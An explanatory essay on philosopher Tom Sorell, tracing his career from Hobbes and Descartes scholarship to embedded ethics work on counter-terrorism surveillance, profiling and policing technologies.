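# Tom Sorell: from Hobbes scholarship to the ethics of surveillance and care robots

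## Who is Tom Sorell, and how did his career reach technology?

Tom Sorell is a Canadian philosopher who has spent nearly all his working life in Britain and is Professor of Politics and Philosophy at the University of Warwick. He made his name with books on two seventeenth-century philosophers, Thomas Hobbes and René Descartes. People who work on police surveillance or on robots for older people mostly read his work in applied ethics, which uses moral theory to judge particular practices such as policing or care. Since 2008 he has spent much of his time working in projects that build or assess these technologies, many of them with European Union funding, and he has written about the moral problems he met there.

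### Education and posts

Sorell entered McGill University in Montreal in 1968 and took his BA in 1972. He told Richard Marshall, who interviewed him for *Innocent Descartes and Sober Hobbes* (2019), that he found political science turgid and history unrewarding, while nothing in philosophy bored him. McGill's philosophers were an odd mix of historians of the subject, analytic philosophers and philosophers of science, and he worked hard for the first two groups. He then had a bad year at an American graduate school, where he was stuck for months on an essay about Bertrand Russell's early views on truth. He says the fear of drying up has kept him writing nearly every day since, which may help to explain his long publication list.

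In 1973 he moved to Balliol College, Oxford, for the BPhil, a graduate degree in philosophy. His thesis argued that Ludwig Wittgenstein's first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, is deeply continuous with *On Certainty*, the notes Wittgenstein wrote at the end of his life. His doctorate, completed in 1978, defended a version of the causal theory of knowledge. On that theory, roughly, a person knows a fact only if the fact helped to cause the person's belief in it. Neither topic suggests his later work on Hobbes or ethics, and Sorell told Marshall that he had not yet begun serious work in ethics when he took the BPhil.

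After teaching temporarily at Oxford colleges, he joined the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, in 1979. He remembers the job as one of the last that British philosophy departments advertised before the Thatcher government's cuts. He published his first books, *Hobbes* (1986) and *Descartes* (1987), while working there.

The University of Essex appointed Sorell Reader in 1992 and professor in 1996. His work there expanded to human rights, and he co-directed the university's Human Rights Centre from 2003 to 2005, according to IAI's speaker profile *Tom Sorell*. Those dates fit the gap between Kevin Boyle's two terms as director, which the university's *Human Rights* lists as 1990 to 2003 and 2006 to 2007. The centre was a good place for a philosopher to learn how lawyers think, since it teaches human rights law alongside philosophy, political theory and sociology, and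 its staff often advise the United Nations and Amnesty International, according to the Royal Anniversary Trust's *University of Essex*.

His later argument about microfinance, the lending of very small sums to poor people so that they can start businesses, shows how he uses the idea of a human right. Marshall asked him whether the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus was right to call microfinance a human right. Sorell began by defining a human right as an entitlement to a basic level of treatment, agreed on by countries, from particular institutions, above all governments. Lying to a friend or reading a sibling's diary is wrong but does not violate a human right. Sorell thinks that whether a government or an anti-poverty agency violates poor people's rights by not offering the loans depends on how the loans work. If governments were willing to give money outright and gifts met basic needs much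 better, no one would have a right to a loan. The same holds if repayment is too hard for the very poor, or if the scheme needs private investors and they stay away. He concludes that there is no human right to microfinance, but insists that rich individuals who give nothing to relieve poverty still act wrongly. Much of his argument depends on facts about lending that a philosopher cannot supply alone.

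Midway through his time at Essex, in 1996–7, Sorell held a fellowship in Harvard's programme on ethics and the professions. In 2006 he took the John Ferguson Chair of Global Ethics at the University of Birmingham and became director of its Centre for the Study of Global Ethics. Leiter Reports, a philosophy blog, reported the move in *Sorell from Essex to Birmingham*. The University of Birmingham's *Global Ethics* describes the centre, founded in 2001, as the first of its kind in the country.

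Birmingham gave Sorell a centre to run, and the timing was lucky. In 2007 the European Union opened its Seventh Framework Programme (FP7), which funded research, including security research, until 2013. Sorell's career reached technology through this programme, and by December 2008 he was leading DETECTER, an FP7 project on counter-terrorism technology. The University of Birmingham's *Influencing Detection Technologies, Counter Terrorism, Ethics and Human Rights* puts the grant at €1.8 million. It's hard to say how much of the move was intellectual and how much was motivated by funding, but a philosopher with a background in human rights and a centre to staff was well placed to apply.

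He moved again in January 2013, to Warwick's politics department, with an affiliation to philosophy, as Leiter Reports announced in *Sorell from Birmingham to Warwick*. It was his first main post outside a philosophy department. But Warwick still entered his work on policing under philosophy when British universities submitted their research for national grading in 2021.

### Did he turn from history to applied ethics?

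Sorell worked on the history of philosophy and applied ethics at the same time, rather than turning from one to the other. In 1987 he published both *Descartes* and *Moral Theory and Capital Punishment*. *Business Ethics*, which he wrote with John Hendry, came out in 1994, between a collection he edited on the rise of modern philosophy (1993) and his *Cambridge Companion to Hobbes* (1996). In 1998 he published a volume of source materials for Descartes and another on health care and insurance. Sorell dates his applied ethics from the late 1980s, and when Birmingham hired him, Leiter Reports already described him as well known for both kinds of work.

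Sorell kept working on the history of philosophy after he began receiving technology grants. He co-edited two collections on early modern philosophy in 2009, while DETECTER was running. From 2014 to 2017, his group at Warwick ran a project funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public research funder, on early modern experimental philosophy and its present-day namesake. The group had other projects at the time on border gates and intercepted phone calls.

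Sorell pursued both strands of work for about twenty years before technology entered either of them. After 2006 the subject of his applied work changed, and perhaps more so the way he did it. A philosopher can write a book like *Moral Theory and Capital Punishment* alone, whereas an FP7 project involves partners in several countries, a budget and reports to deliver.

### The Interdisciplinary Ethics Research Group

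Sorell has done most of this work through the Interdisciplinary Ethics Research Group (IERG) in Warwick's politics department. Its members use moral and political philosophy to find ethical problems in technologies, financial practices and development programmes, and then try to influence the policy or design. They advise police, intelligence officers, emergency workers and technology developers, sit on ethics boards and run training, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities, in *Interdisciplinary Ethics Research Group* (2023).

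The group's staff are a few permanent academics and a changing set of research fellows. *Understanding the Ethics of Security and Policing*, the University of Warwick's 2021 submission, names John Guelke, Katerina Hadjimatheou and Christopher Nathan as fellows who worked with Sorell on security. Joshua Kelsall joined later. According to PhilPeople's *Joshua Kelsall*, he wrote a doctoral thesis on trust and auditing and has since worked on several of the group's projects in turn. Keith Hyams, a political theorist who works on climate, health and risk, came to Warwick in 2014 and leads his own projects.

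Almost all the money comes from outside the university. The main sources have been FP7 and its two successors, Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe, along with the British research councils. A list that the University of Warwick keeps under *Previous Research (and Ethics Advisory work)* gives an idea of the spread:

- a system for identifying anonymous speakers in lawfully intercepted calls (2014–2018)
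- a four-year FP7 project on automated border control
- research on who owed what to whom after the financial crisis (2012–2015)
- a study of West African culture, meant to help prevent cybercrime (2016–2017)
- work with British credit unions on responsible lending (2017)

Ethicists' share of the budget in a big technical project can be tiny. IDIRA, an FP7 project on sharing data and emergency procedures in large disasters, had eighteen partners and a budget of about €5.66 million. The University of Warwick's *Keith Hyams* lists Hyams as the project's ethics adviser, at £11,000. The share can also be larger. In HYDROHEAL, a current project on gels for mending bone, Warwick's part is about €800,000 of €6.45 million, which covers engagement with users as well as ethics.

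It is harder to establish when the group began, but it must have existed in some form before Sorell joined Warwick in 2013. He told Marshall in 2019 that grants to IERG had supported much of his applied work since 2006. Warwick's list of the group's projects includes work from 2008 onwards, and its entry for a 2010 study of border guards' ethics, commissioned by the EU border agency Frontex, lists Birmingham's global ethics centre as the IERG team's previous home.

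Sorell brought both colleagues and grants to Warwick. Guelke, who had been his research fellow on DETECTER in Birmingham, started at Warwick on 1 January 2013, as did Hadjimatheou. Sorell also brought three projects that had begun in 2012: the one on the financial crisis, SURVEILLE, on surveillance, and ACCOMPANY, on a robot companion for older people. All three appear in a profile of him from about 2013 by the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) at Cambridge. The team probably formed around his Birmingham grants from 2006 and became a Warwick group in January 2013. It is unclear whether it used the name IERG before the move.

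Another grant that moved with him was a Global Uncertainties Leadership Fellowship, which the Economic and Social Research Council awarded under a security research programme shared by several research councils. Sources differ on its dates. The University of Birmingham announced it in *Professor Tom Sorell awarded Global Uncertainties Leadership Fellowship* as a three-year award to begin in October 2012. CSaP gives 2013–15, and Sorell's University of Warwick staff page, *Tom Sorell*, gives 2013–2016.

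Warwick's 2021 submission settles the dates as April 2013 to April 2016, since it gives the months and the grant reference. The change of university most likely delayed the start. CSaP's end date looks like a mistake, and the same profile also lists DETECTER as finishing in 2012, when Birmingham's record gives December 2011. Times Higher Education listed the award at £297,121 while he was still in Birmingham, but Warwick's later figure is £348,319.

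### Why he prefers to work inside projects

Only 40% of Sorell's fellowship was for research. The other 60% was for what the council called leadership, which meant getting other researchers, particularly developers of security technology, to notice the ethical side of what they were making.

Sorell calls this way of working "embedded", meaning that the philosopher works inside a technical or professional project instead of commenting on it from outside. He told Marshall that he and his colleagues had been embedded with engineers, police and intelligence officers, city planners, pathologists and cybersecurity officials. In INDECT, for example, engineers were writing software to detect crimes and security threats automatically, and between 2010 and 2012 Sorell's team advised both the developers and the police on ethical problems as they came up. An outside critic would normally see such a system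 only once it was finished, when the expensive decisions are hard to reverse.

Sorell told Marshall that he would much sooner do this work than add to the "painfully overspecialized journal literature in philosophy". His complaint seems to be about philosophers writing for a handful of other philosophers, since he still publishes steadily in journals. In 2024 he had articles in *Policing* and in the *International Journal of Intelligence and CounterIntelligence*, whose readers include people who do the jobs he writes about. A 2023 paper with Ricky Li, on the scanners that turn tissue slides into digital images, appeared in *Digital Society*.

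Ethicists embedded in a project lose some independence. If the project's budget pays their salary, they have some reason to want the project to go well and to stay on good terms with partners who might invite their group into the next one. Their advice can still be good, but readers have reason to check whether they ever told the engineers or the police anything unwelcome. Sorell's record on surveillance and care robots is detailed enough to check this.

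### His position in late 2026

Sorell is still Professor of Politics and Philosophy at Warwick, but it is less certain that he still heads the research group. His staff page listed him as head of IERG in June 2026, as did a second University of Warwick profile, also called *Tom Sorell*, in August. Yet the group has changed its name. Hyams was still using the old one in May 2025, in *SSH and ethics expertise* (2025), an entry on b2match, a website where researchers look for project partners. By March 2026, University of Warwick slides for possible partners called the group the Interdisciplinary Ethics and Society Research Group and listed Hyams and Jessica Sutherland as contacts. A 2026 b2match entry names Hyams as the group's leader.

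Both of Sorell's profiles use the old name, so they may be out of date. The newer documents all suggest that Hyams now runs the group, but the evidence is thin.

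## What did he argue about Hobbes and Descartes?

Sorell's first books on Hobbes and Descartes explain what the two men thought. In two later books, *Descartes Reinvented* (2005) and *Emergencies and Politics* (2013), he starts from each philosopher's system, drops what he thinks nobody can defend today, and applies the rest to current problems. He told Luc Foisneau in an interview, *Normative political philosophy, history of philosophy and how to combine them* (2022), that neither of the later books is a work in the history of philosophy.

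### Hobbes's argument, and how much science it needs

Hobbes, who wrote during and after the English Civil War, asked what life would be like without any government, a condition he called the state of nature. People there share no standard of good and bad. Each has the "right of nature", the right to judge for himself what he needs to survive and how to get it. Some people are aggressive, and others often cannot identify them until it is too late, so even peaceful people have reason to strike first. The result is a war of all against all. Since everyone fears death, everyone has a reason to accept a deal in which each person promises to give up the right of nature if the others do the same. They transfer it to a third party, the sovereign, who then decides for all of them by making law. Subjects may refuse to obey only if their own lives are in danger.

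This gives sovereigns very wide discretion. In *Emergencies in Sober Hobbesianism* (2018), Sorell imagines a sovereign who sincerely but irrationally expects an invasion from another planet and thinks that radio signals will repel it. Hobbes's principles allow him to spend lavishly on transmitters.

Hobbes also had a physics, which explained everything in nature as bodies in motion, and readers have often assumed that his politics depends on it. Sorell has argued since *Hobbes* (1986) that people can understand the politics without the physics. Hobbes did think that a science of the passions, itself based on the study of motion, could supply the starting points of politics, and he follows that route in *Leviathan*. But he also offers a shorter route through everyday experience. People lock up their belongings and go out armed, and they know from introspection what fear is. Sorell told Marshall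 that this is enough to convince anyone that other people may be dangerous.

The order in which Hobbes published his books supports this reading. He planned three volumes, on body, man and the citizen, in that order. But he published the last, *De cive*, first, in 1642, and expected readers to understand it without the other two.

Everyday experience supports only part of the argument, though. A locked door shows that people fear theft, but not that they would all be at war if the government disappeared. Much of Sorell's later revision of Hobbes concerns the gap between these two claims.

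### From Hobbes to sober Hobbesianism

Sorell begins *Emergencies and Politics* with individuals. In an emergency there is a risk of great harm, and someone has to act quickly to prevent or limit it. If lying or stealing is the only way to save a life, it is permissible and sometimes obligatory, though people who negligently caused the danger have less of an excuse. Unlike some philosophers, Sorell thinks ordinary morality still applies in an emergency, because it already ranks saving a life above most other things.

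In a large public emergency, most people may start to behave as if everything were permitted, which Sorell calls a moral "black hole". He thinks black holes are rare, but that governments should still prevent emergencies or develop routines for them, such as fire drills and ambulance services, partly so that private individuals don't have to play God.

Hobbes is an obvious philosopher to consult on public emergencies, because war is the standard example of one. Sorell agrees with him that the state must protect life before most other things, but thinks Hobbes exaggerated in three places.

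Sorell questions Hobbes's view of how easily disagreement leads to war. Hobbes thought war could grow out of academic disputes and the speeches of powerful men who felt undervalued, and he suspected that any government by more than one person would become indecisive and split into factions. Sorell argues that only some disagreements threaten the peace, and that a group can look after security if its procedures are impartial and fast.

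Hobbes also wrote as if war were always just below the surface, even among law-abiding people, so that a widespread challenge to the sovereign would immediately bring it back. Sorell thinks Hobbes underrates habits of civility. The longer a stable government has lasted, the less likely it is that only force keeps its people peaceful.

The remaining exaggeration concerns detachment, the ability to see one's own interests as some among many. Hobbes thought most people were very bad at this, and Sorell argues that this creates a dilemma. Hobbes sets no qualifications for becoming sovereign, so presumably anyone could, yet a good sovereign has to put the people's interests above his own. If ordinary people can do that, they could keep the peace through detachment and would not need to submit to anyone. If they can't, Hobbes has to explain who is fit to rule. Sorell thinks the only way out is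 to admit that detachment is difficult but possible, which allows for a democracy of people who can manage it.

A defender of Hobbes could reply that a sovereign doesn't need detachment. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a king's private interest is the same as the public interest, since a king is rich and strong only if his subjects are. But he concedes in the same chapter that a king may take everything a subject owns to enrich a favourite. Self-interest is therefore not a reliable substitute for detachment, and Sorell's dilemma mostly remains.

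Without the exaggerations, there is no need for a dictator, and detached citizens could make laws for their own security democratically. Sorell calls this position neo-Hobbesianism and rejects it too, because it still treats security as the purpose of the state and liberty as only whatever the security laws leave alone. People care about marriage, their children and their work, and staying alive is a condition of most of these things but not their purpose. Sober Hobbesianism therefore takes autonomy, meaning leading one's own life, as its organising value, and security of life limits how people may exercise it.

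Sorell gives the example of someone who likes to stroll through a city at night, studying the people who come out. The state should normally leave him alone. If he catches a dangerous virus during an epidemic, the state may quarantine him for a while, because his walks could now kill someone. He still has as much reason to value his walks, and he should be free to resume them when the danger has passed.

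The liberal half of the theory comes from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the state should help people to lead autonomous lives. Sorell takes from him the claims that rights rest on people's interest in their own well-being, that the right to life is fundamental, and that autonomy depends on stable, non-violent "social forms", meaning shared practices such as marriage or the professions. He also accepts Raz's view that individuals and the state have a duty not to damage people's ability to reason critically, and even a duty to improve it. These duties may matter most to Sorell, since critical reasoning can weaken an attachment before anyone fights over it. Sorell calls his position "modestly perfectionist", meaning that the state may help people to choose better but should use force only when self-restraint fails.

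Sorell disagrees with Raz about how far people can step outside their social forms. Raz is wary of the idea, but Sorell wants people to be able to judge any practice, however old, by whether it injures people or shortens their lives.

### What may a sober Hobbesian state forbid?

If most disagreement is harmless, the state needs some way to identify the dangerous kind. Sorell's answer is the "fundamentalist attachment", an attachment to something a person would rather kill or die for than lose. The object can be a religion, a country or even one's children.

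Parents' love for their children rarely threatens public order. When parents separate, though, a family court can recognise the strength of their attachment without letting it decide custody, and neither parent may abduct the child or resist the order by force. Sorell is harsher on public causes. He wants schools to make asking for reasons a habit, and to discourage people from settling arguments by quoting a text treated as unchallengeable, such as the Koran or Mao's Little Red Book. He suggests that the methods of Anglo-American philosophy might help, although Hobbes thought philosophical disputes helped to cause wars. Sorell would also let the state punish recruitment to violent groups and some public declarations of willingness to kill or die for a cause. He argues that only a threat to biological life justifies violence, so nobody may kill to save a way of life.

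Sorell's view raises an obvious worry about free speech. Someone has to decide which attachments are too extreme, and his definition covers a hunger striker who would die for a cause as well as a bomber who would kill for one. A nervous government could abuse so broad a definition. Sorell admits that he is less tolerant of fundamentalist speech than ordinary liberals are, and says he doesn't think this is wrong. He gives a better reply elsewhere in the chapter, where he proposes a narrower test under which the state may limit such speech if it is likely to produce violence among its audience. This test would usually protect the hunger striker's speech, but it is much closer to what ordinary liberals already accept.

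### Schmitt, Walzer and "human security"

Other theorists of emergency have wanted the state to protect more than life. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and an admirer of Hobbes, wrote during the constitutional crises of the Weimar Republic and later joined the Nazi party. Like Hobbes, he preferred one decision-maker to many, and worked out what a normal state should look like from what an emergency requires. But Sorell thinks their most important difference is over what the state is for. Schmitt held that it exists to realise a people's image of itself against its enemies, if necessary in a fight to the death, and that a dictator is the best channel for the people's will, whereas Hobbes thought that the state exists for public safety and that citizens should not die for national myths. Sorell had claimed ten years earlier, in *Schmitt, Hobbes and the Politics of Emergency* (2003), that the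 shortcomings of Schmitt's theory do not always come from Hobbes.

Sorell finds a milder version of the same fault in the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer thinks a community faces a "supreme emergency" when an enemy threatens both its members' lives on a large scale and their long-established way of life. In his view, its government may then set aside its normal scruples and fight ruthlessly, even if the community is undemocratic and very unequal. Sorell would also let a government do normally forbidden things when the threat is large and imminent enough, but only to save lives.

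This line may not hold in every case. If an invader credibly promises to kill nobody who submits, and only a threat of death justifies violence, it is hard to see what entitles the country to fight. Yet most people think it may fight, which is harder for Sorell to explain than for Walzer.

The "human security" approach, which goes back to a 2003 report by Amartya Sen and Sadako Ogata, widens the idea of security in a different direction. Its supporters count violations of social and economic rights as threats to security, even when nobody's life is in immediate danger. Sorell objects that full security would then require ending disadvantage or inequality, whereas the idea of a threat to life is clear and uncontroversial. He also thinks a liberal government may put its own citizens' security before foreign aid or humanitarian intervention when they conflict.

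He draws this contrast a bit too sharply. He told Marshall that insecurity in Hobbes's sense includes severe deprivation caused by war, and he told Foisneau that public safety for Hobbes includes not only peace but also the "harmless liberty" to work and prosper. If hunger caused by war counts as insecurity, Sorell needs a further argument for excluding hunger caused by drought.

### Detention without charge after 9/11

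After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and Britain began to hold some terrorism suspects for long or even indefinite periods without charge. In November 2001 Britain formally set aside part of its obligations under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects liberty. Liberals objected that these measures violated the suspects' rights. Sorell argues that the measures fail on Hobbes's own terms, though one might expect a follower of Hobbes to side with the government.

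He relies on Hobbes's idea of a "good law". Such a law must be necessary for security, and looking like a security measure is not enough. A night curfew might keep criminals away from their victims, but it defeats its own purpose if it also stops food supplies or makes people angry enough to revolt. A good law must also apply equally to everyone.

Sorell first doubts that Britain was in a continuing emergency. The London bombings of July 2005 were an emergency, but it was short and local, and people soon went back to something like normal life. The government's own strategy included a long effort to persuade British Muslims to reject extremism, which could not have stopped an imminent attack. He also doubts that the detentions were necessary. Prosecutors can usually charge a suspect if there is clear evidence that he is dangerous, and without such evidence it's hard to see what shows that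 he needs to be detained. Finally, the rules were unequal because they did not apply to violent gangs and serial killers, who may be just as dangerous to the public.

He does not rule out extraordinary measures, but he thinks they should have time limits, need approval from people who know the normal legal rules, or go through a proper legislative process in normal times. He thinks Britain came closer to this than the United States did at Guantanamo, where the executive largely invented the tribunal system itself.

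The weak point is the claim that evidence of danger can usually support a charge. Intelligence services may know things that a court can't hear, and British courts did not admit intercepted phone calls as evidence. Sorell sees the problem and would rather change the rules of evidence, because he thinks losing one's liberty is worse than losing one's privacy. The argument is still useful because it addresses whether a measure works, which matters even to someone who cares only about security and has no reason to listen to an argument from suspects' rights.

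### Is it still Hobbes?

Philosophers rarely use Hobbes in this way. Shane Courtland, who edited *Hobbesian Applied Ethics and Public Policy* (2019), observes that policy debates routinely draw on Kant, Bentham and Mill but have largely left Hobbes out. The publisher's page for Sorell's *Emergencies and Politics* quotes two favourable reviewers. Maximilian Jaede, in the journal *Hobbes Studies*, called the book an outstanding example of how to apply Hobbes to present concerns, and Daniel Statman found Sorell convincing on moral black holes. Publishers choose which lines to quote, so these quotations are a poor guide to the book's weaknesses.

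Perhaps the strongest objection to the book is that it keeps very little of Hobbes. Sorell gives up the absolute sovereign, the ever-present danger of war and the idea that the state exists to provide security, and he takes his account of autonomy from Raz. A liberal might say the result is Raz's theory with a firmer stance against violence. Sorell would accept part of this, since he calls the theory a variety of liberalism and says the book is not about Hobbes. But the ideas he keeps from Hobbes do contribute to the theory. The test of good law gives people who are unmoved by rights a reason to oppose bad security measures, and the refusal to let anyone kill for a way of life separates Sorell even from Walzer, who is not a follower of Schmitt.

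### Innocent Cartesianism and the limits of science

Sorell had already treated Descartes in much the same way. Descartes held that God decreed an order in nature, and that people can discover it through reason, a God-given capacity that does not depend on the senses. Sorell calls this whole system "unreconstructed Cartesianism". He thinks philosophers can still defend "innocent Cartesianism", which leaves out the proofs of God's existence and the claim that all knowledge rests on them. He told Marshall that Descartes included some of this material partly to make his physics look religiously orthodox.

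The largest part of what Sorell keeps from Descartes is realism, the view that the world is a certain way whatever anyone experiences or believes. Science can discover objective truths about such a world. But a realist has to take scepticism seriously, because if truth doesn't depend on experience, experience might mislead people badly. Sorell also keeps Descartes's view that people make beliefs their own by finding reasons for them, and the view that the mind has a first-person side that no outside description captures.

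Sorell argues that several analytic philosophers have reinvented Descartes's ideas without noticing, even though analytic philosophers often blame him for major mistakes. Colin McGinn, for example, thinks the link between brain and consciousness may be beyond human understanding, and Descartes said something similar about the union of mind and body. In the chapter on the mind in *Descartes Reinvented*, Sorell is sympathetic to Galen Strawson's "naturalised Cartesianism" but rejects part of it, because he thinks Descartes was right to resist a purely naturalistic account of the mind.

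Dennis Des Chene, a historian of early modern philosophy, reviewed *Descartes Reinvented* for the *Journal of the History of Philosophy* in 2007. The publisher's page quotes him as finding Sorell's interpretations largely sound, "given the intention with which they are offered". The qualification is fair. Descartes needed God to explain why careful reasoning reaches the truth, and without God his realism has no such guarantee. Sorell can say that he never meant to defend Descartes's original argument, which he considers unstable anyway. That answers the complaint that he misreads Descartes, but a sceptic can still ask why anyone should trust science to describe a world that might be quite different from how it appears. Modern realists in general face this question, so it doesn't count against Sorell in particular.

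Sorell had earlier written about the limits of science in *Scientism* (1991). There he criticized naturalism, roughly the view that natural science is the model for all real knowledge, which he thought many philosophers, especially American ones, had taken too far. He thinks science reaches objective truth in its own domain, but that brain science doesn't explain everything about the mind and Darwinism doesn't explain everything about human motives. He also counts mathematics, philosophy and ethics as sources of systematic knowledge, and thinks none of them reduces to natural science. This is easiest to believe about mathematics, where people can check a proof and agree, and harder to believe about ethics, because moral philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

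### His defence of moral theory

A moral theory, in the sense Sorell defends, uses a few general principles to explain why actions are right or wrong. A utilitarian, for instance, says that keeping promises is right because it increases welfare. The influential British moral philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that such theories were useful. Sorell had admired Williams's criticism of utilitarianism, but told Foisneau that he became very critical of Williams's scepticism about moral theory in general when he wrote *Moral Theory and Anomaly* (1999).

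In the book, he tests moral theory on practices it seems unable to handle: business, public office, deep green environmentalism and radical feminism. Public office raises the problem of "dirty hands", where a politician seems obliged to do wrong for the greater good. Sorell concludes that very little in these practices is beyond moral theory. His interest in emergencies began with the same book, since they too can look like situations where ordinary morality stops applying.

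Sorell also disagrees with Walzer about dirty hands, the subject of Walzer's classic 1973 paper. As Sorell reads it, the paper implies that a good person could stay out of politics and remain morally spotless. Sorell argues that someone with a talent for public life may have a duty to use it, and that other people may be able to keep their hands clean in private life only because a few are willing to take the moral risks of office.

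The disagreement between theories is a more serious problem for Sorell, because a defender of moral theory has to say which one to apply. Like Derek Parfit, he believes the main theories can be reconciled. His view of the death penalty, the subject of his 1987 book, combines ideas from Kant and Mill. He thinks death can be a fitting punishment for aggravated murder if nobody disputes the facts. His example is the Moors murders of the 1960s, in which the killers tortured children and recorded some of it on tape. He still opposes the death penalty in practice, because courts convict innocent people and nobody can undo an execution.

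## What did he conclude about surveillance and policing?

Sorell worries about mistakes in surveillance, as he does about mistakes in court, but he thinks the police may secretly watch people to prevent a very serious crime, provided they have evidence for choosing those people. He developed this view in DETECTER, the counter-terrorism project he led at Birmingham, and later turned to newer technologies. He has also joined several committees that advise the British police on ethics.

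### DETECTER and its private meetings

After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, European police put more effort into preventing attacks. Their new tools included data mining, which means searching large databases for suspicious patterns, and cameras designed to detect odd behaviour. According to DETECTER's *Final Report Summary*, no government had made a comprehensive list of the moral and human rights risks of these tools, let alone studied those risks.

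During DETECTER's three years, Sorell and John Guelke did the philosophy in Birmingham, while the partners worked mainly on law. The partners were the European University Institute in Florence, the University of Zurich, and universities and human rights institutes in Lund, Oslo, Åbo and Copenhagen. The key partner was Martin Scheinin in Florence, who for part of the project was also the United Nations' first Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism.

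Unusually, the project held six two-day meetings between May 2009 and May 2011. Each had an open part for journalists, community groups and others, and a closed part under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. In the closed sessions, companies and counter-terrorism officers described their technology, and lawyers, ethicists and campaigners questioned them about it.

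At the third meeting, a speaker presented Xplico, a program that intercepts internet traffic and reconstructs the emails, calls and web pages in it. The work was part of INDECT, a project on automatic crime detection that Sorell's team was also advising. Xplico was open source, and participants objected to making such an invasive tool available to everyone. They also doubted whether it was proportionate to use some of the technologies with no particular crime in mind.

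It is harder to tell whether the meetings changed anything. In its submission to the 2014 national grading of research, the University of Birmingham claimed that DETECTER had influenced codes of conduct for border-control technology, the way police officers review applications for surveillance, and the privacy features of new products. Four people who had attended the meetings supplied supporting statements: a former member of the West Midlands counter-terrorism unit, a research officer at the border agency Frontex, the managing director of a company called Epic, and a product director at Smiths Detection, which makes scanners. They were well placed to say what they had learned, but they were not neutral judges of the project, and the university had an interest in getting a good grade.

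### When may the police watch people in secret?

Sorell set out the project's moral basis in a 2009 paper, *The Moral Risks of Preventive Policing*. He defines preventive policing as anything the police do to identify and prevent a specific crime or type of crime. This can include secret surveillance and the infiltration of criminal groups. The moral difficulty is that the police act before anyone has committed the crime, so they may intrude on someone who was never going to commit it.

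In 2005, the Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, recommended that police use special investigation techniques only against serious crime, choose the least intrusive technique that will work, and preserve the suspect's right to a fair trial. Sorell argues that liberal political theory supports these limits. The summary that DETECTER published in May 2010 explains which liberal theory he means.

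Sorell chose a modified version of Kant's theory, which holds that the state exists to protect each person's freedom on the same terms as everyone else's. John Locke's theory also protects liberty, but Sorell thinks it makes utopian assumptions about human beings, and a theory of policing can't assume that people will mostly behave well. Hobbes made no such assumption, but he gave all power to the sovereign. Sorell rejected this, as he did again later in his sober Hobbesianism. The objection is especially strong for secret surveillance, since a ruler who decides alone whom to watch, and never has to tell anyone, can easily watch his critics.

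The Kantian theory also explains what privacy is for. Sorell understands it mainly as room to think about how to live, and to choose a plan of life, without interference from others. Liberal theory adds room for intimate relationships that nobody else scrutinises and for harmless ways of pursuing happiness that outsiders don't get to criticise. Someone planning a bombing can't complain that the police have interfered with a harmless plan of life, but the people he lives with can.

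Sorell therefore allows secret surveillance only if the police hope to prevent a very serious crime, such as a terrorist attack, and have evidence for their choice of targets. He justifies this partly by the deaths that terrorism causes and partly by the contempt he thinks terrorist groups show for impartiality. Impartiality is the principle that institutions should give everyone's interests equal weight, and it is central to the design of a liberal state.

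He accepts profiling, which means picking out suspects by characteristics they share with known offenders, if it too is based on evidence. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose that ten million people include 100 terrorists, and that a profile picks out 99 of them while wrongly picking out only one innocent person in a thousand. The police would have a list of about 10,100 people. The profile is very good evidence in one sense, because people on the list are far more likely than others to be terrorists, but about 10,000 of them, or 99%, would be innocent.

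In a 2010 paper on profiling, Sorell and Guelke argued that how far the police may intrude depends on how relevant their evidence is and how serious a harm they are trying to prevent. So a weak profile might justify a second look at someone's travel records, but not a microphone in their bedroom. Sorell also says that the police must not combine profiling with detention and trial procedures that a government has changed specially for terrorism. If an innocent person who is flagged still has the ordinary protections of criminal law, the mistake should do them much less harm.

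None of this fully answers the complaint that profiling is unfair to the groups it singles out. Even if a religious or ethnic characteristic were correlated with a particular kind of attack, innocent members of the group would still get more police attention than other people. Sorell's rules limit how much each of them suffers, but don't explain why those people in particular should bear the burden of everyone's safety.

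Sorell argues in the paper that the state may restrict actions that contribute to terrorism but not thoughts about it or their expression, even when the speaker sympathises with terrorists. He concludes that Britain was wrong to make the "glorification" of terrorism a crime in the Terrorism Act 2006.

He had become less tolerant by the time of *Emergencies and Politics*. His argument there for punishing recruitment to violent groups is consistent with the earlier paper, since recruitment can count as an action that contributes to terrorism. But he seems to have changed his mind about punishing declarations of willingness to kill or die, which may only express a thought.

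### Ranking the technologies

A police force also has to choose between technologies, and a general theory of privacy isn't enough to decide whether a hidden camera is worse than a phone tap. Guelke's first review of products for DETECTER used a grid of eight kinds of use, from normal use to outright abuse, against five kinds of harm. The second expanded this to fifteen possible misuses and eight dangers. By the fifth, after a suggestion from a colleague in Zurich, the team was trying out a simpler format that compared nine technologies in a few tables, three of which covered the main moral risks Sorell and Guelke had identified.

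These risks are intrusion, error and the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or association because they fear being watched. The chilling effect is closely connected with a loss of trust in the authorities. Sorell and Guelke concluded that surveillance technologies are least likely to damage trust or chill political activity if people regard them as unintrusive, if they search only for information directly related to preventing violent crime, and if they are unlikely to leave an innocent person under lasting suspicion.

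Airport body scanners are a good test of this approach. They detect weapons or explosives hidden under clothing, and early models showed the operator a fairly detailed picture of the passenger's naked body. This was a serious intrusion, and everyone in the queue was subject to it. The other two risks are much smaller. If the scanner mistakes a harmless object for a weapon, a search usually clears the passenger within minutes. The scan also reveals nothing about anyone's politics or friends, so it gives people little reason to stay away from a demonstration.

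The risks of data mining are almost the opposite. Nobody sees a body, and most people never learn that a computer has checked their records. But the search may cover their contacts and reading as well as anything dangerous, and a false match can stay in a database for years without their knowing there is an error to correct. So it makes more sense to ask which risk is high in each technology, so that the developer knows what to fix, than to ask which of the two is worse overall.

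The developer of a scanner could fix its privacy problem. When Smiths Detection presented one of its products at the first closed meeting, in Birmingham in May 2009, Scheinin replied that most of the threat to privacy would disappear if software, rather than a person, examined the images. But the software may raise more false alarms, leading to more searches by hand, which many passengers would find at least as intrusive as a picture.

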